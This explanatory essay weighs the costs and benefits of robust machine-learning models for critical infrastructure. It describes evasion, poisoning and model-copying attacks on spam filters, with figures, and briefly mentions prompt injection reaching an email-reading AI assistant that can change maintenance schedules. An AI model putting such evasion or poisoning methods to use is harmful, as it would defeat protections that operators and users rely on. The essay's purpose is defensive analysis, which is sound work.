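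Official assessments have not provided better numbers. US agencies had to assess the risks of AI in each critical infrastructure sector by January 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 17 assessments from nine agencies, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that all the agencies had done assessments but none had fully covered what such an assessment requires. The activities GAO looked for included identifying uses of AI, evaluating the level of risk and identifying ways to reduce it, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges DHS to Update AI Risk Assessment Guidance, Template*.

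The Department of Homeland Security was partly at fault. Its guidance did not have the agencies fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how likely an attack was, and a decision about how much protection to buy depends on both.

### When a robust model pays for itself

A company can train a model to resist false inputs, but the robust model is usually less accurate on ordinary ones. Ordinary models use weak correlations that improve their accuracy on average. For example, a detector might learn that a slight ripple in one flow meter often comes before a pump failure. An attacker can easily forge or remove the ripple, so a robust model learns to ignore it and misses some real failures.

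Raff and colleagues compare the two models by their expected cost. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model loses, and p the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Let an ordinary error cost 1 unit and an error caused by an attacker cost r units. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, so its average cost per prediction is

(1 − p)(1 − A) + rp

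They also assume that no attack fools the robust model. It still makes its usual share of mistakes, 1 − A + z, and on an attacked input such a mistake costs r. Its average cost is therefore

(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + rp(1 − A + z)

At the break-even point the two costs are equal. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − A) from both gives

rp = (1 − p)z + rp(1 − A + z)

and collecting the terms that contain z gives

rpA = z(1 − p + rp), so z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

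The robust model is worth having if it loses less accuracy than this. Raff and colleagues' later equations differ slightly, apparently by mistake. One lacks a z in one term, and another has a minus sign where the first equation implies a plus. Both also appear in their 2023 preprint. Their result for r = 1, z = pA, agrees with the formula here.

For a model that is 95% accurate, the formula gives:

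| Cost of an adversarial error, relative to an ordinary one (r) | Share of inputs attacked (p) | Accuracy worth giving up (z) | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.95 points | 94.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 8.6 points | 86.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 47.5 points | 47.5% |

If a detector makes one prediction a minute, a p of 0.01% means someone attacks it for about an hour a year, and 0.001% means about an hour every eleven years. The rarest attacks in the table justify the largest sacrifice because the harm from each error grows faster than the number of attacks falls.

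A yes-or-no detector with an accuracy of 47.5% would do worse than a coin toss, and no operator would keep it. It is still the better choice under the formula because the only alternative there is an unprotected model, which is even more expensive at those stakes. A plant could also take away the model's authority to act alone, or not use the model at all.

The 8.6-point figure also depends on every attack on the ordinary model succeeding. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which grey-box attacks under realistic conditions succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. If only a third of attacks succeed, the accuracy worth giving up falls to a third, or 2.9 points. The robust model will also let some attacks through, which lowers the figure further.

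Training adds to the price. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at between $40 and $100,000, and say that a robust one can easily need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. They take these estimates from work published in 2018 and 2019, so current prices may differ. Let d be the extra training cost per prediction, measured in ordinary errors. The break-even point becomes

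z = (rpA − d) / (1 − p + rp)

Suppose the ordinary detector costs $1,000 to train and the robust one $100,000, and the company retrains once a year. At one prediction a minute, the extra $99,000 is about $0.19 per prediction. If an ordinary error wastes $1 of an operator's time, d is 0.19. At the attack rates in the table, the robust detector would lose money with r = 1 or r = 1,000, even if it were as accurate as the ordinary one. With r = 100,000 it could still save money, but the accuracy worth giving up for it falls from 47.5 to 38 points, or to about 10 points if the company retrains every quarter.

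A vendor that sold the same detector to 100 plants could divide the training cost among them, which would make d very small. For widely sold products, the lost accuracy therefore matters much more than the training cost.

For a plant, p is the least reliable number in the calculation. With r = 100,000, raising p from 0.0001% to 0.01% raises the accuracy worth giving up from 8.6 to 86.4 percentage points. Nobody knows where in that range a typical water utility falls, and the assessments that GAO reviewed would not have helped to narrow it. The formula is more useful for AI systems that people attack every day, because a company can estimate p from its own records.

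### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers choose their targets partly by what they stand to gain, so p tends to rise with r. They also choose when to attack. Tricking a model into shutting down a generator does the most harm on the coldest evening of the year, and an average cost per error will understate that harm. A robust model might deter such an attacker, a benefit the formula doesn't count. Or the attacker might switch to an unprotected controller, and the company would have paid for the robust model and still suffered the harm.

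Adding up average costs also hides the danger of a flaw shared by many sites. Suppose 50 generators each have a 1% chance of a false shutdown in a given year. If their faults are unrelated, ten of them will almost never shut down on the same evening. If all 50 run the same model, an attacker who finds its flaw may be able to shut them all down together. The expected number of shutdowns can be 0.5 a year in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer. But a grid that can easily cover the loss of one generator may fail if it loses all 50 at once.

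An attack on refrigeration in France shows how many sites attackers can hit at once, although it involved ordinary controls and not AI. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers gained access to the refrigeration controls of about 700 supermarkets and other businesses, according to the Greek news site Proto Thema. Some freezers went from −27°C to more than 50°C, and *Le Monde* counted at least 15 fires. If only one freezer had spoiled, an insurance claim could have dealt with the loss. France has accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of the attack. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* places it among several suspected Iranian operations against physical equipment.

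A company that enters only its own losses also leaves out the losses of other people. When a water utility has to tell a town to boil its water, the utility pays for engineers and repairs, while households and restaurants bear much of the rest. If the utility bears a tenth of the total harm, it would use r = 100 where society as a whole would use r = 1,000. With p at 0.01%, the accuracy worth giving up then falls from 8.6 points to 0.94, so a sensible choice for the utility would leave the town with too little protection.

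An average also doesn't distinguish a certain loss of $100,000 a year from a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing $1 billion. A small utility could absorb the certain loss but might not survive losing $1 billion, and savings from quieter years can't bring back someone killed in an accident. People buy insurance against losses they couldn't absorb, although it costs them more on average than it pays out.

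All these omissions, except the attacker who switches to another route, are reasons for more protection than the formula suggests. They don't show that the protection should be a robust model.

### Cheaper changes around the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should change the system around a model before they try to make the model robust. These changes add work or inconvenience, but they reduce the number of attacks without reducing accuracy. According to the formula, when r is 1,000 and p starts at 0.01%, a fixed rule that blocked nine out of ten attacks would lower the accuracy worth giving up from 8.6 points to 0.94. A robust model would then have to be almost as accurate as an ordinary one to be worth using.

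One recommended defense against evasion is to restrict when a model makes predictions and who can request them. A company can require users to register with a credit card or a security key, or add rules that people have written and checked. It can also retrain the model every few months, so an attack prepared against the old version may no longer work. Finally, it can have experts check a random sample of predictions, which gives an upper limit on how many are attacks.

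There are other defences against model theft and training data leaks. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise so outsiders can't learn much about any single record. The US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have used it, although the noise reduces accuracy somewhat. A company can also keep its original training data on an offline computer and put hidden marks in the working copy, so it can recognise the data if someone steals it.

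This is good advice for many uses of AI, and the attacks of 2026 support it, since basic measures such as disconnecting exposed controllers would have stopped many of them. But Raff and colleagues did not test their proposals experimentally, and they set the values behind their risk ratings by judgement. Even they rate black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic and call a robust model an important defence in such cases.

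Some of the changes also work less well in a plant. Regular retraining gives an attacker regular opportunities to poison a detector, and three months between versions would be plenty of time to prepare an evasion attack like that of Erba and colleagues. To show with 95% confidence that attackers alter less than 1% of inputs, experts need to check about 300 random predictions and find no attack. For 0.001%, they need to check about 300,000. Random checks therefore take the least work where the stakes are low and attacks are common, and are hardly practical where a single rare attack could be disastrous.

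Barriers around a model can also have gaps that nobody knows about. MeriTalk quotes CISA's warning that even water utilities with mature security should check their outside connections, because attackers were reaching equipment through cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed and sometimes not documented. The FBI and its partners describe tampering in which attackers disabled the shutdown and alarm rules that should have limited the damage. A rule stored in the controller that runs the process it protects is only as safe as that controller. The same is true of a robust model stored there, since an intruder who can rewrite the controller's program can remove the model.

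Raff and colleagues make exceptions to their general advice for organisations that offer attackers a high reward, supply models to others, or belong to or serve a government. They recommend that these organisations do a full risk assessment and use robust versions of the models most at risk. Many utilities fit at least one of these descriptions. A city water department is part of local government, and an electricity company may face a hostile state that has the resources to try several routes at once. The general advice therefore suits an average business better than an operator of critical infrastructure.

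A robust model helps such an operator most when an attacker can influence the model's inputs, for example through the sensors of one remote station, but cannot reach the controller or the rules that limit it.

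## What security does a spam filter need?

Spammers try to fool mail filters every day, but most successful attacks do little harm to the company running the filter. An advert that gets through wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. Blocking a legitimate message can do more harm, but the recipient can usually find it in a spam folder. Musser and Garriott (2021), in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, contrast the simple response to spam with the response to an intruder, where staff may have to decide whether to shut down machines or cut off part of a network.

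### How innocent words get spam past a filter

The first filters blocked mail from known spammers' addresses, or mail that contained words such as "free", and often caught legitimate messages too. Since the early 2000s, filters have learned from examples instead. A common type, the naive Bayes filter, gives each word w a weight:

weight(w) = log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ]

P(w | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word w, and P(w | legitimate) is the same probability for legitimate mail. A word that is twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam has a weight of about −0.7. The filter adds up the weights of all the words in a message, plus a constant for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

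Suppose the threshold is 0 and a spam message scores +5, which means the filter rates it about 150 times as likely to be spam as not. The spammer adds innocent words, such as "meeting" and "agenda", that contribute −0.7 each. Seven of them lower the score to 5 − 4.9 = 0.1, and the filter still blocks the message. An eighth lowers it to 5 − 5.6 = −0.6, and the message goes through with its offer and link unchanged.

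In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested this form of evasion on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up weights, but the maximum entropy filter sets its weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. It missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms.

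An attacker with no access to the filter had to guess which words would help a message get through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better.

An attacker with an account behind the filter could do better still by sending test messages. They started with a legitimate message and changed it into spam one word at a time until the filter blocked it. That message was only just spam, so one good word was usually enough to get it through, and the attacker could try the words of a dictionary on it one by one. A longer version of the method also found out which words had the strongest effect. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

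| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes: words added | Test messages | Maximum entropy: words added | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Testing for good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Testing for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The guessing figures slightly overstate how well an attacker would do, because they use the best of four word lists for each filter, and the best list for one filter was the worst for the other. The more accurate filter was easier to fool when the attacker could send it test messages, because it gave a few words very large weights. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spam messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

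Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the testing attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After Lowd and Meek added examples of the attack to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before any attack. But the spam in the final test used the same word lists as the examples, whereas a real spammer would look for new words. They "assume (and hope!)" that the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find such words.

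### How spam can poison the next version of a filter

Retraining exposes a spam filter to poisoning, as it does a plant's anomaly detector. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by sending it messages stuffed with ordinary words. The victim correctly labels these messages as spam, and the retrained filter then treats the ordinary words as signs of spam. It blocks legitimate mail, so its users may switch it off.

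The researchers trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages, each containing 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, made it misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were only about 1% of the training set but a much larger share of its text. An attack with 204 messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. A filter that refused to learn from enormous messages would probably have resisted this version of the attack, though an attacker could spread the words over more messages.

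A more precise attack aimed to block a specific message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a customer to miss a competitor's bid, and who sends spam containing the competitor's name and products. With 300 attack messages and a 5,000-message training set, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target message changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. There were only 20 targets, so this is a rough estimate.

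One defence tested each new message by training small filters with and without it, and rejected the message if it made the filters noticeably worse. It caught every message in the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It missed the precise attack, which harms only a message that has yet to arrive.

These results come from a filter trained on one organisation's mail almost two decades ago. An attacker would presumably find it much harder to supply 1% of the training data for a provider with billions of users.

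### How researchers copied Proofpoint's filter

Filters can also leak information that makes evasion easier. The mail filter from the security company Proofpoint wrote its spam scores into message headers, which mail programs normally hide. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that trained a copy of the scoring model on collected scores. The copy showed which words earned good scores. Pearce and Landers used this knowledge to write messages that got past the live system, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities.

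Scores made the copying easier because they reveal more than a verdict. In the example above, an attacker who sees the score drop from 5 to 4.3 learns a word's weight from a single test. If the filter reveals only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker first has to find a message close to the threshold, and even then learns only whether a word moves it across that threshold.

The public record of the flaw, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), describes the attacker's goal as delivering malicious mail. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) nevertheless rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low. Proofpoint explains that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, that most customers also use a newer engine whose scoring changes in real time for each recipient, and that the copied model plays no part in detecting viruses. Outsiders could collect scores from the bounce messages that some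 customers' servers sent when mail arrived for a nonexistent address. Customers could stop this by rejecting such mail earlier or by removing the scores from the headers.

The vendor assigned the rating itself, and the detailed breakdown includes only a small loss of confidentiality, not the harm a delivered message might do. Still, Raff and colleagues also judge the risk to be low, because the researchers had not attacked the other parts of Proofpoint's system.

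### What Gmail does now

Gmail combines several models with checks that do not depend on them. It blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. In September 2025, Google repeated the 99.9% figure for phishing and malware, and Android Authority (2025) reported that Gmail had 2.5 billion users.

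Ten million unwanted messages a minute is 14.4 billion a day. If 0.1% get through, about 14 million of them reach inboxes daily, or one per user about every six months. The true number may be higher, because Google supplies these percentages itself and cannot count attacks that nobody recognises. The average is also a poor guide to how many reach a person whom an attacker targets.

The content of attacks changes quickly. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. User reports provide new examples. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) describes a language model that reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day as before and helps block 20% more spam.

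Google also delays fewer than 0.05% of messages for more thorough phishing analysis. Gmail can open attachments in an isolated virtual machine to see what they do, and it can warn users about a dangerous link when they click it. A spammer who finds the right innocent words still has to get past these checks, which use different evidence.

### Requirements for an ordinary filter

The attacks and defences suggest a short list of requirements, most of them fairly cheap:

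- Retrain often, because a good word stops being useful once the filter has seen it in enough spam. Each new version should first pass an automatic test on a fixed set of legitimate mail, in case somebody has poisoned the training data.
- Hide the scores from senders, because scores let an attacker measure the effect of each word directly.
- Limit probing, because test messages help an attacker find good words or copy the model. A provider can't stop spammers from opening accounts, but it can look for thousands of nearly identical messages arriving at one of them.
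- Keep blocked mail in a quarantine from which users can recover it, because the filter will make mistakes even when nobody attacks it.
- Put further checks behind the filter, such as scans of attachments and links, because some harmful mail will always get through.

More expensive measures are harder to justify. The break-even formula favours a robust model when attacks are frequent, as they are here, but it also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With a spam filter, an ordinary mistake often does more harm than a successful attack, which is the reverse of the usual case. Suppose a robust filter stops 50 more spam messages a week in an office but quarantines 10 more legitimate ones. If deleting a spam message takes 3 seconds and recovering a legitimate one takes a minute, the office saves 150 seconds a week and loses 600.

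Making the filter more robust may not add much security either. When Lowd and Meek limited the size of the weights in their maximum entropy filter, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words. That would raise the lowest figure in the table from 9 words to between 14 and 18, and a spammer can add words with almost no effort.

It is also not worthwhile to randomize the filter's answers to mislead an attacker who sends test messages. The attacker can repeat each test and average the results, while the randomness adds errors to the filtering of everyone's mail. A plant might require an engineer to approve every change to its anomaly detector, but this would not make sense for a spam filter, because one that gets new rules every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day.

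These judgements assume that the filter runs on the provider's own servers. Cylance, by contrast, sold its malware detector to home users, so anyone could study a copy for as long as they liked. Researchers fooled it with an attack similar to the good-word attack, and Raff and colleagues consider robust training one of the few workable defences for the detector.

### When a spam filter is no longer low-stakes

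The European Union's AI Act places almost no duties on ordinary spam filters, which is appropriate for a filter that mainly keeps adverts out of an inbox. But the same filter may also have to block phishing messages aimed at the account of an engineer who can log in to a plant's control system from home.

Suppose attackers send the plant's engineers 1,000 phishing messages a year. The filter lets 1% through, and one in 20 recipients of those messages types a password into the attackers' page. The attackers then get about one password every two years. If they learn to fool the filter half the time, they get about 25 a year. If remote access requires only a password, each stolen password could lead to an intrusion, so the filter's robustness matters a great deal.

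If the company also requires a physical security key that works only with the genuine login page, an attacker can't log in with a stolen password alone. The filter is as easy to fool as before, but the plant's security no longer depends on it catching every message that tries to steal a password. The key does not stop malicious attachments, so the company needs a separate check for those.

Two flaws in Proofpoint's mail software show a similar difference. The flaw that allowed spam scores to be copied received a severity score of 3.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-19680* (2020), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 8.8 to a flaw that let malformed messages bypass checks including virus detection. The second flaw involved no attack on AI, but it was more serious because it could deliver malicious software to a user, although Proofpoint (2020) points out that the user would still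 have to open the attachment.

If an AI assistant reads mail and can use tools, a prompt injection can work before anyone has seen the message. If the assistant can change a maintenance schedule, a malicious message that the filter misses can affect a pump. The assistant should have no access to the quarantine, because it could otherwise still read the instructions in a blocked message.

In these cases, the stakes for a component are at least as high as for anything that relies on it without a further check. So if a schedule relies on an assistant, the assistant relies on a filter, and there is no check at either step, the stakes for the filter are at least as high as for the schedule.

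A further check counts only if it can catch what the component missed. The same wording may well get past a second filter trained on the same mail. An engineer who trusts a message because it reached the inbox is still relying on the first filter. Almost everything in a company connects to something important, so following the rule by hardening every component would be ruinously expensive. Adding a check is often cheaper. A company can give its control engineers security keys, or require a person to approve the assistant's changes, without changing the filter.

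The rule also applies to mail that the filter wrongly blocks. Some equipment sends its alarms by email, and an engineer on call may have no other way to learn that a tank is overflowing. Quarantining an alarm is little better than deleting it if nobody checks the quarantine until morning. An attacker could also try to get the alarm blocked, as the imagined contractor did with a rival's bid. The plant should send urgent alarms through a second channel that bypasses the filter, such as an automatic phone call.

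## What security does AI in a power or water plant need?

A company can let a spam filter act alone because people can usually undo its mistakes. In a power or water plant, a wrong output can wreck a machine or injure someone, so the more a model can do without a person's approval, the more protection it needs. CISA's hypothetical generator model starts with very little authority, since it only predicts failures 30 days ahead from read-only data. The company could raise that authority in steps. Each step needs its own safeguards as well as those of the steps before it:

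| What the model may do | What a successful attack could cause | What becomes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Write an offline report | Needless repairs, or wear that nobody notices until the generator fails | No way back into the plant from the model; inspections that don't depend on it |
| Advise the operator on shift | The operator stops a healthy generator or keeps a failing one running | A person who really checks, with independent sensors |
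| Act within fixed limits | Lost output up to the limit, perhaps at many sites together | Limits outside the model, a separate safety system, a return to conventional control, an off switch |
| Act freely | Sudden loss of power at the worst moment, or a wrecked generator | Evidence of extremely high reliability, even under attack |

Some companies don't know which step they are on. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% could send data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure whether another 26% could. Such a system often combines an AI platform,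 a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. Finding out costs little compared with any other safeguard, and companies need the answer to choose the others.

### An offline report

In the offline version, the model works outside the plant on copies of the generator's readings. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes this data out and the AI system has no persistent connection back in. A server inside the plant sends the readings to a buffer outside, where the model's software collects them and staff can audit the transfers. If the link can carry data only outwards, an intruder who takes over the model can't use the link to reach the generator.

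The one-way link does not stop false readings, which travel outwards just as true ones do. A vendor may also have a separate connection for updating or repairing the software, which can give an intruder the way in that the one-way link was meant to remove. Even without an attacker, copying data can cause trouble because it takes up capacity on the plant's network. This is presumably why CISA's example sets a limit of 80% of the network's bandwidth.

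CISA also suggests a statistical check for unusual predictions. If the model normally flags two of the company's 50 generators each month and suddenly flags 12, the company should find out why before ordering parts. The check is much weaker against an attacker who hides wear from the model, because a month with no warnings looks almost normal. The company should therefore keep inspecting some of the generators that the model rates as healthy.

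In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear plants from the Halden research project in Norway, Bye (2026) warns that mistakes in offline maintenance can leave hidden faults that affect safety once the plant is running. But Bye expects AI to be easier for people to oversee in offline maintenance than in the control room, because they have more time to think.

### Advice to an operator

If the model's warnings go straight to the operator on shift, the operator may have only minutes to decide, and their judgement becomes the main safeguard. An attacker then has to fool a person as well as the model, but in experiments, people often followed false advice even when they had the information to reject it.

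*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) describes an experiment similar to control-room work. Its 56 participants, all engineering students, trained on a simulated life-support system in which valves leaked or stuck and sensors failed. Fourteen then diagnosed the faults without help, while the other 42 had a computer aid that displayed a diagnosis. For some, the aid also listed or carried out the repair. The researchers warned these 42 that the aid could be wrong and told them to check each diagnosis.

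After 18 correct diagnoses, the diagnostic aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 people using the aid followed it. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but they spent no longer on each reading than usual, while the people who noticed the error slowed down. A record that an operator opened the right screens before pressing "approve" is therefore poor evidence that they checked the diagnosis.

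With only 42 people, the true share who would follow the false diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 58%. Students may also do worse than experienced operators, and other research gives some support for this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among US military cadets.

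Even experts sometimes follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists changed their minds to agree with an AI system in 67 of 560 assessments, and in 38 of those 67 they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, but this figure understates how often people follow wrong advice, because the AI gave good advice in many of the assessments. The rate for wrong advice matters more here because an attacker makes sure that the advice is wrong.

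Several conditions common in plants weaken the human check. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that both novices and experts become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that complacency is more likely when the automation is highly reliable. An operator may therefore be less prepared for an attack on a model that has been right for two years than on one that is wrong every week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors if doing so took extra effort. A control screen should therefore make rejecting the AI's advice at least as easy as accepting it.

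Training can help, but perhaps only against the kinds of failure it includes. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training. These participants later overlooked fewer faults when the aid gave no alarm, but they followed false diagnoses as often as the others. Drills for the generator's operators should probably include false advice as well as missing warnings. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", a language model that gives operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert. It would be best to try this in a simulator.

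The students could trust the readings on their screens, but an attacker in a real plant may have forged those too, to match the false advice, and then even a careful operator would approve it. CISA advises training staff to check AI outputs by other means, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading, or their own senses. An engineer who puts a handheld thermometer on a bearing gets a reading that nobody on the network can change, but the engineer has to go to the machine, which may be many kilometres away. A second sensor may give little protection if it is wired to the same controller as the first.

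Operators also need few enough alarms to take each one seriously. CISA advises comparing a model's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 50 generators once a day, or 18,250 times a year, and a failure is approaching in ten of those checks. If the model catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks, operators receive 9 real alarms and about 182 false ones. Even at this low error rate, they would receive about 20 false alarms for each real one, before an attacker added any.

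Explanations may do little to help people spot bad advice from AI. CISA encourages operators to request them and to look for models that people can interpret, but calls it an open question whether the available tools are good enough for OT. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students and 12 nurses. Accurate AI predictions of medical emergencies improved the participants' performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones made it worse by more than 100%. Notes that pointed out the relevant patient data, and sometimes contradicted the prediction, had very little influence.

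Explanations can also show an attacker which readings to forge, so a plant might lose some security and gain little in return. Bye distinguishes between explaining a model's inner workings and explaining the reasons for its conclusion. Operators mostly need reasons they can check, for example that a bearing has warmed by 12°C in a week under constant load. Most could do without a ranking of the inputs that most influenced the model.

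### Action within fixed limits

A person can approve an action only if there is time. In the 2012 experiment, even people with a correct aid needed an average of 21 to 29 seconds to order the right repair. If a fault can destroy a machine in five seconds, the response has to be automatic. Conventional protection already covers many such faults, but a company may want the model to respond to patterns that fixed rules miss.

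Suppose the model is allowed to lower the output of a 100-megawatt (MW) generator to no less than 90 MW, and by no more than 1 MW a minute. Software outside the model rejects any command that breaks these limits. An attacker who completely controls the model's output still can't use it to shut down the generator, and would need at least ten minutes to lower the generator's output by 10 MW. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends putting such checks between the AI and the controller, according to Help Net Security. He also recommends flagging values outside the normal operating range and requiring a person to approve changes that affect safety.

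Limits on each generator may not be enough to protect the grid. If an attacker fools the same model at 50 generators, the grid loses 500 MW in ten minutes, as much as the output of five generators, even if every command is within its limit. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total change across all generators. An attacker could also move the output up and down within the limits all day, which would add wear much as the delayed messages in *Baiting AI* did. Limiting the number of changes per day would reduce this wear.

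Some dangerous actions are hard to rule out with a simple limit. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists constraints on an agent's output in a power system, including voltage limits, thermal limits on equipment and feasible power flows. A program can check these for a grid in a steady state. But as *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) notes, steady-state results alone cannot establish that the grid will remain stable after a disturbance. A command could pass all the checks and still leave the grid in a state where it would become unstable if a line failed.

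If the limits fail or someone removes them, a separate safety system can still trip the generator, for example when it spins too fast. Bye thinks this separation may let a plant use AI safely even if the AI is not safe. The company would confine the model to a few known inputs and outputs, test it for that use, and base its safety claims on the conventional back-up. Bye cites a learned controller in the chemical industry that kept a tank at the right level where a classic controller could not be used.

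That argument fails if the model and the safety system share a sensor. Suppose a model in a water plant sets the chlorine dose, and a safety system stops the dosing pump if the chlorine level gets too high. If the model misses a dangerous level one time in 100 and the safety system one time in 1,000, both miss it one time in 100,000, as long as their failures are unrelated. But if both use the same analyser, an attacker who makes it read low can make the model add chlorine and keep the safety system from stopping the pump. A second analyser with its own connection restores some independence. A dosing pump too small to deliver a dangerous amount is better still, because it limits the dose even if every reading is false.

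A safety system may also protect the equipment without protecting the customers. The safe state for a generator is usually off, and an attacker who wants a blackout also wants it off. The attacker might even forge the safety system's readings to make it shut down a healthy generator. Even an excellent safety system therefore doesn't justify giving the model unlimited authority to stop generators.

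### Returning to conventional control

A plant that lets a model act must also be able to run without it. CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or people, for example when the model's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. For the generator, a simple rule could calculate a reasonable output from the load and temperature, and take over if the model's commands stayed too far from that output for more than a minute.

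Setting the threshold is difficult. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. A model that acts on its own would need a far stricter threshold, because nobody filters out its mistakes. An attacker may also keep the model's errors just within the threshold, or exceed it to force the plant onto a less efficient system. If the rule relies on the same forged readings as the model, it may not detect any difference.

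Attackers can also make a cloud-based model unavailable. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes "denial-of-tokens" attacks, which use up the processing an organisation has bought from an AI service or trigger the service's usage limits. The guidance tells infrastructure operators to keep manual fallbacks ready.

Few operators seem able to run their plants by hand for long. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports another SANS survey, in which only 15% of respondents said they could do so for more than 48 hours. More automation could reduce that share. In the 2012 experiment, participants who had used the most automated aid for two hours became slightly worse at controlling the system by hand, though no worse at diagnosing faults, while those with simpler aids improved at manual control. The experiment was too short to show what years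 of reliance would do, but operators would be unwise to assume that their skills will last without practice.

Scheduled periods without the model would let staff practice working without it and would test the off switch. CISA wants plans for bypassing or replacing an AI component, and contracts that let the operator disable a vendor's AI features. It also recommends keeping a list of everything that relies on the model. If a maintenance schedule and a load plan both use the model's fault score for a generator, switching off the model could leave them working from an old score that still looks valid. A physical switch that disconnects the model's output is safer than a switch in the model's own software, which may fail when that software does.

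Logs can help staff decide when to switch the model off, and afterwards help investigators find out what happened. CISA recommends recording the model's inputs and outputs with their times, under an identity different from those of people and ordinary machines. If the model sent its commands through an engineer's account, an investigator couldn't easily tell whether the engineer or the model had lowered a generator's output. Even with a separate identity, an intruder could steal the model's credentials and send commands under its name. The company should also store the logs where neither the model nor its account can change them.

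### Free action and the case for more automation

A model with free action could stop, start and load the generator without approval or fixed limits. An attacker could use it to trip the generator at any time, or to hide a fault and keep the generator running until it broke. The separate safety system might prevent the worst physical damage but would not keep the power on.

Operators still have good reasons to want more automation. In a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, unplanned downtime cost an average of $288,563 an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026). If this figure applied to the generator, waiting ten minutes for approval would cost about $48,000. The vendor sells products to prevent such losses, so the figure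 deserves some caution, but downtime is clearly expensive.

People also make mistakes without any help from AI. In the 2012 experiment, unaided participants diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly, while those with a correct aid reached almost 100%. When the aid was wrong, 57% still got the diagnosis right. If w is the share of wrong advice, the two approaches do equally well when

1 − 0.43w = 0.91, so w ≈ 0.21

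By this rough calculation, people make fewer mistakes with an aid than without one unless more than about a fifth of its advice is wrong. An operator who refused all AI because it might be attacked could therefore have more accidents. But the calculation counts every mistake equally, and one caused by an attacker may do far more harm than others. The calculation also supports only the use of a model to advise people, and doesn't show that the model should be allowed to act freely.

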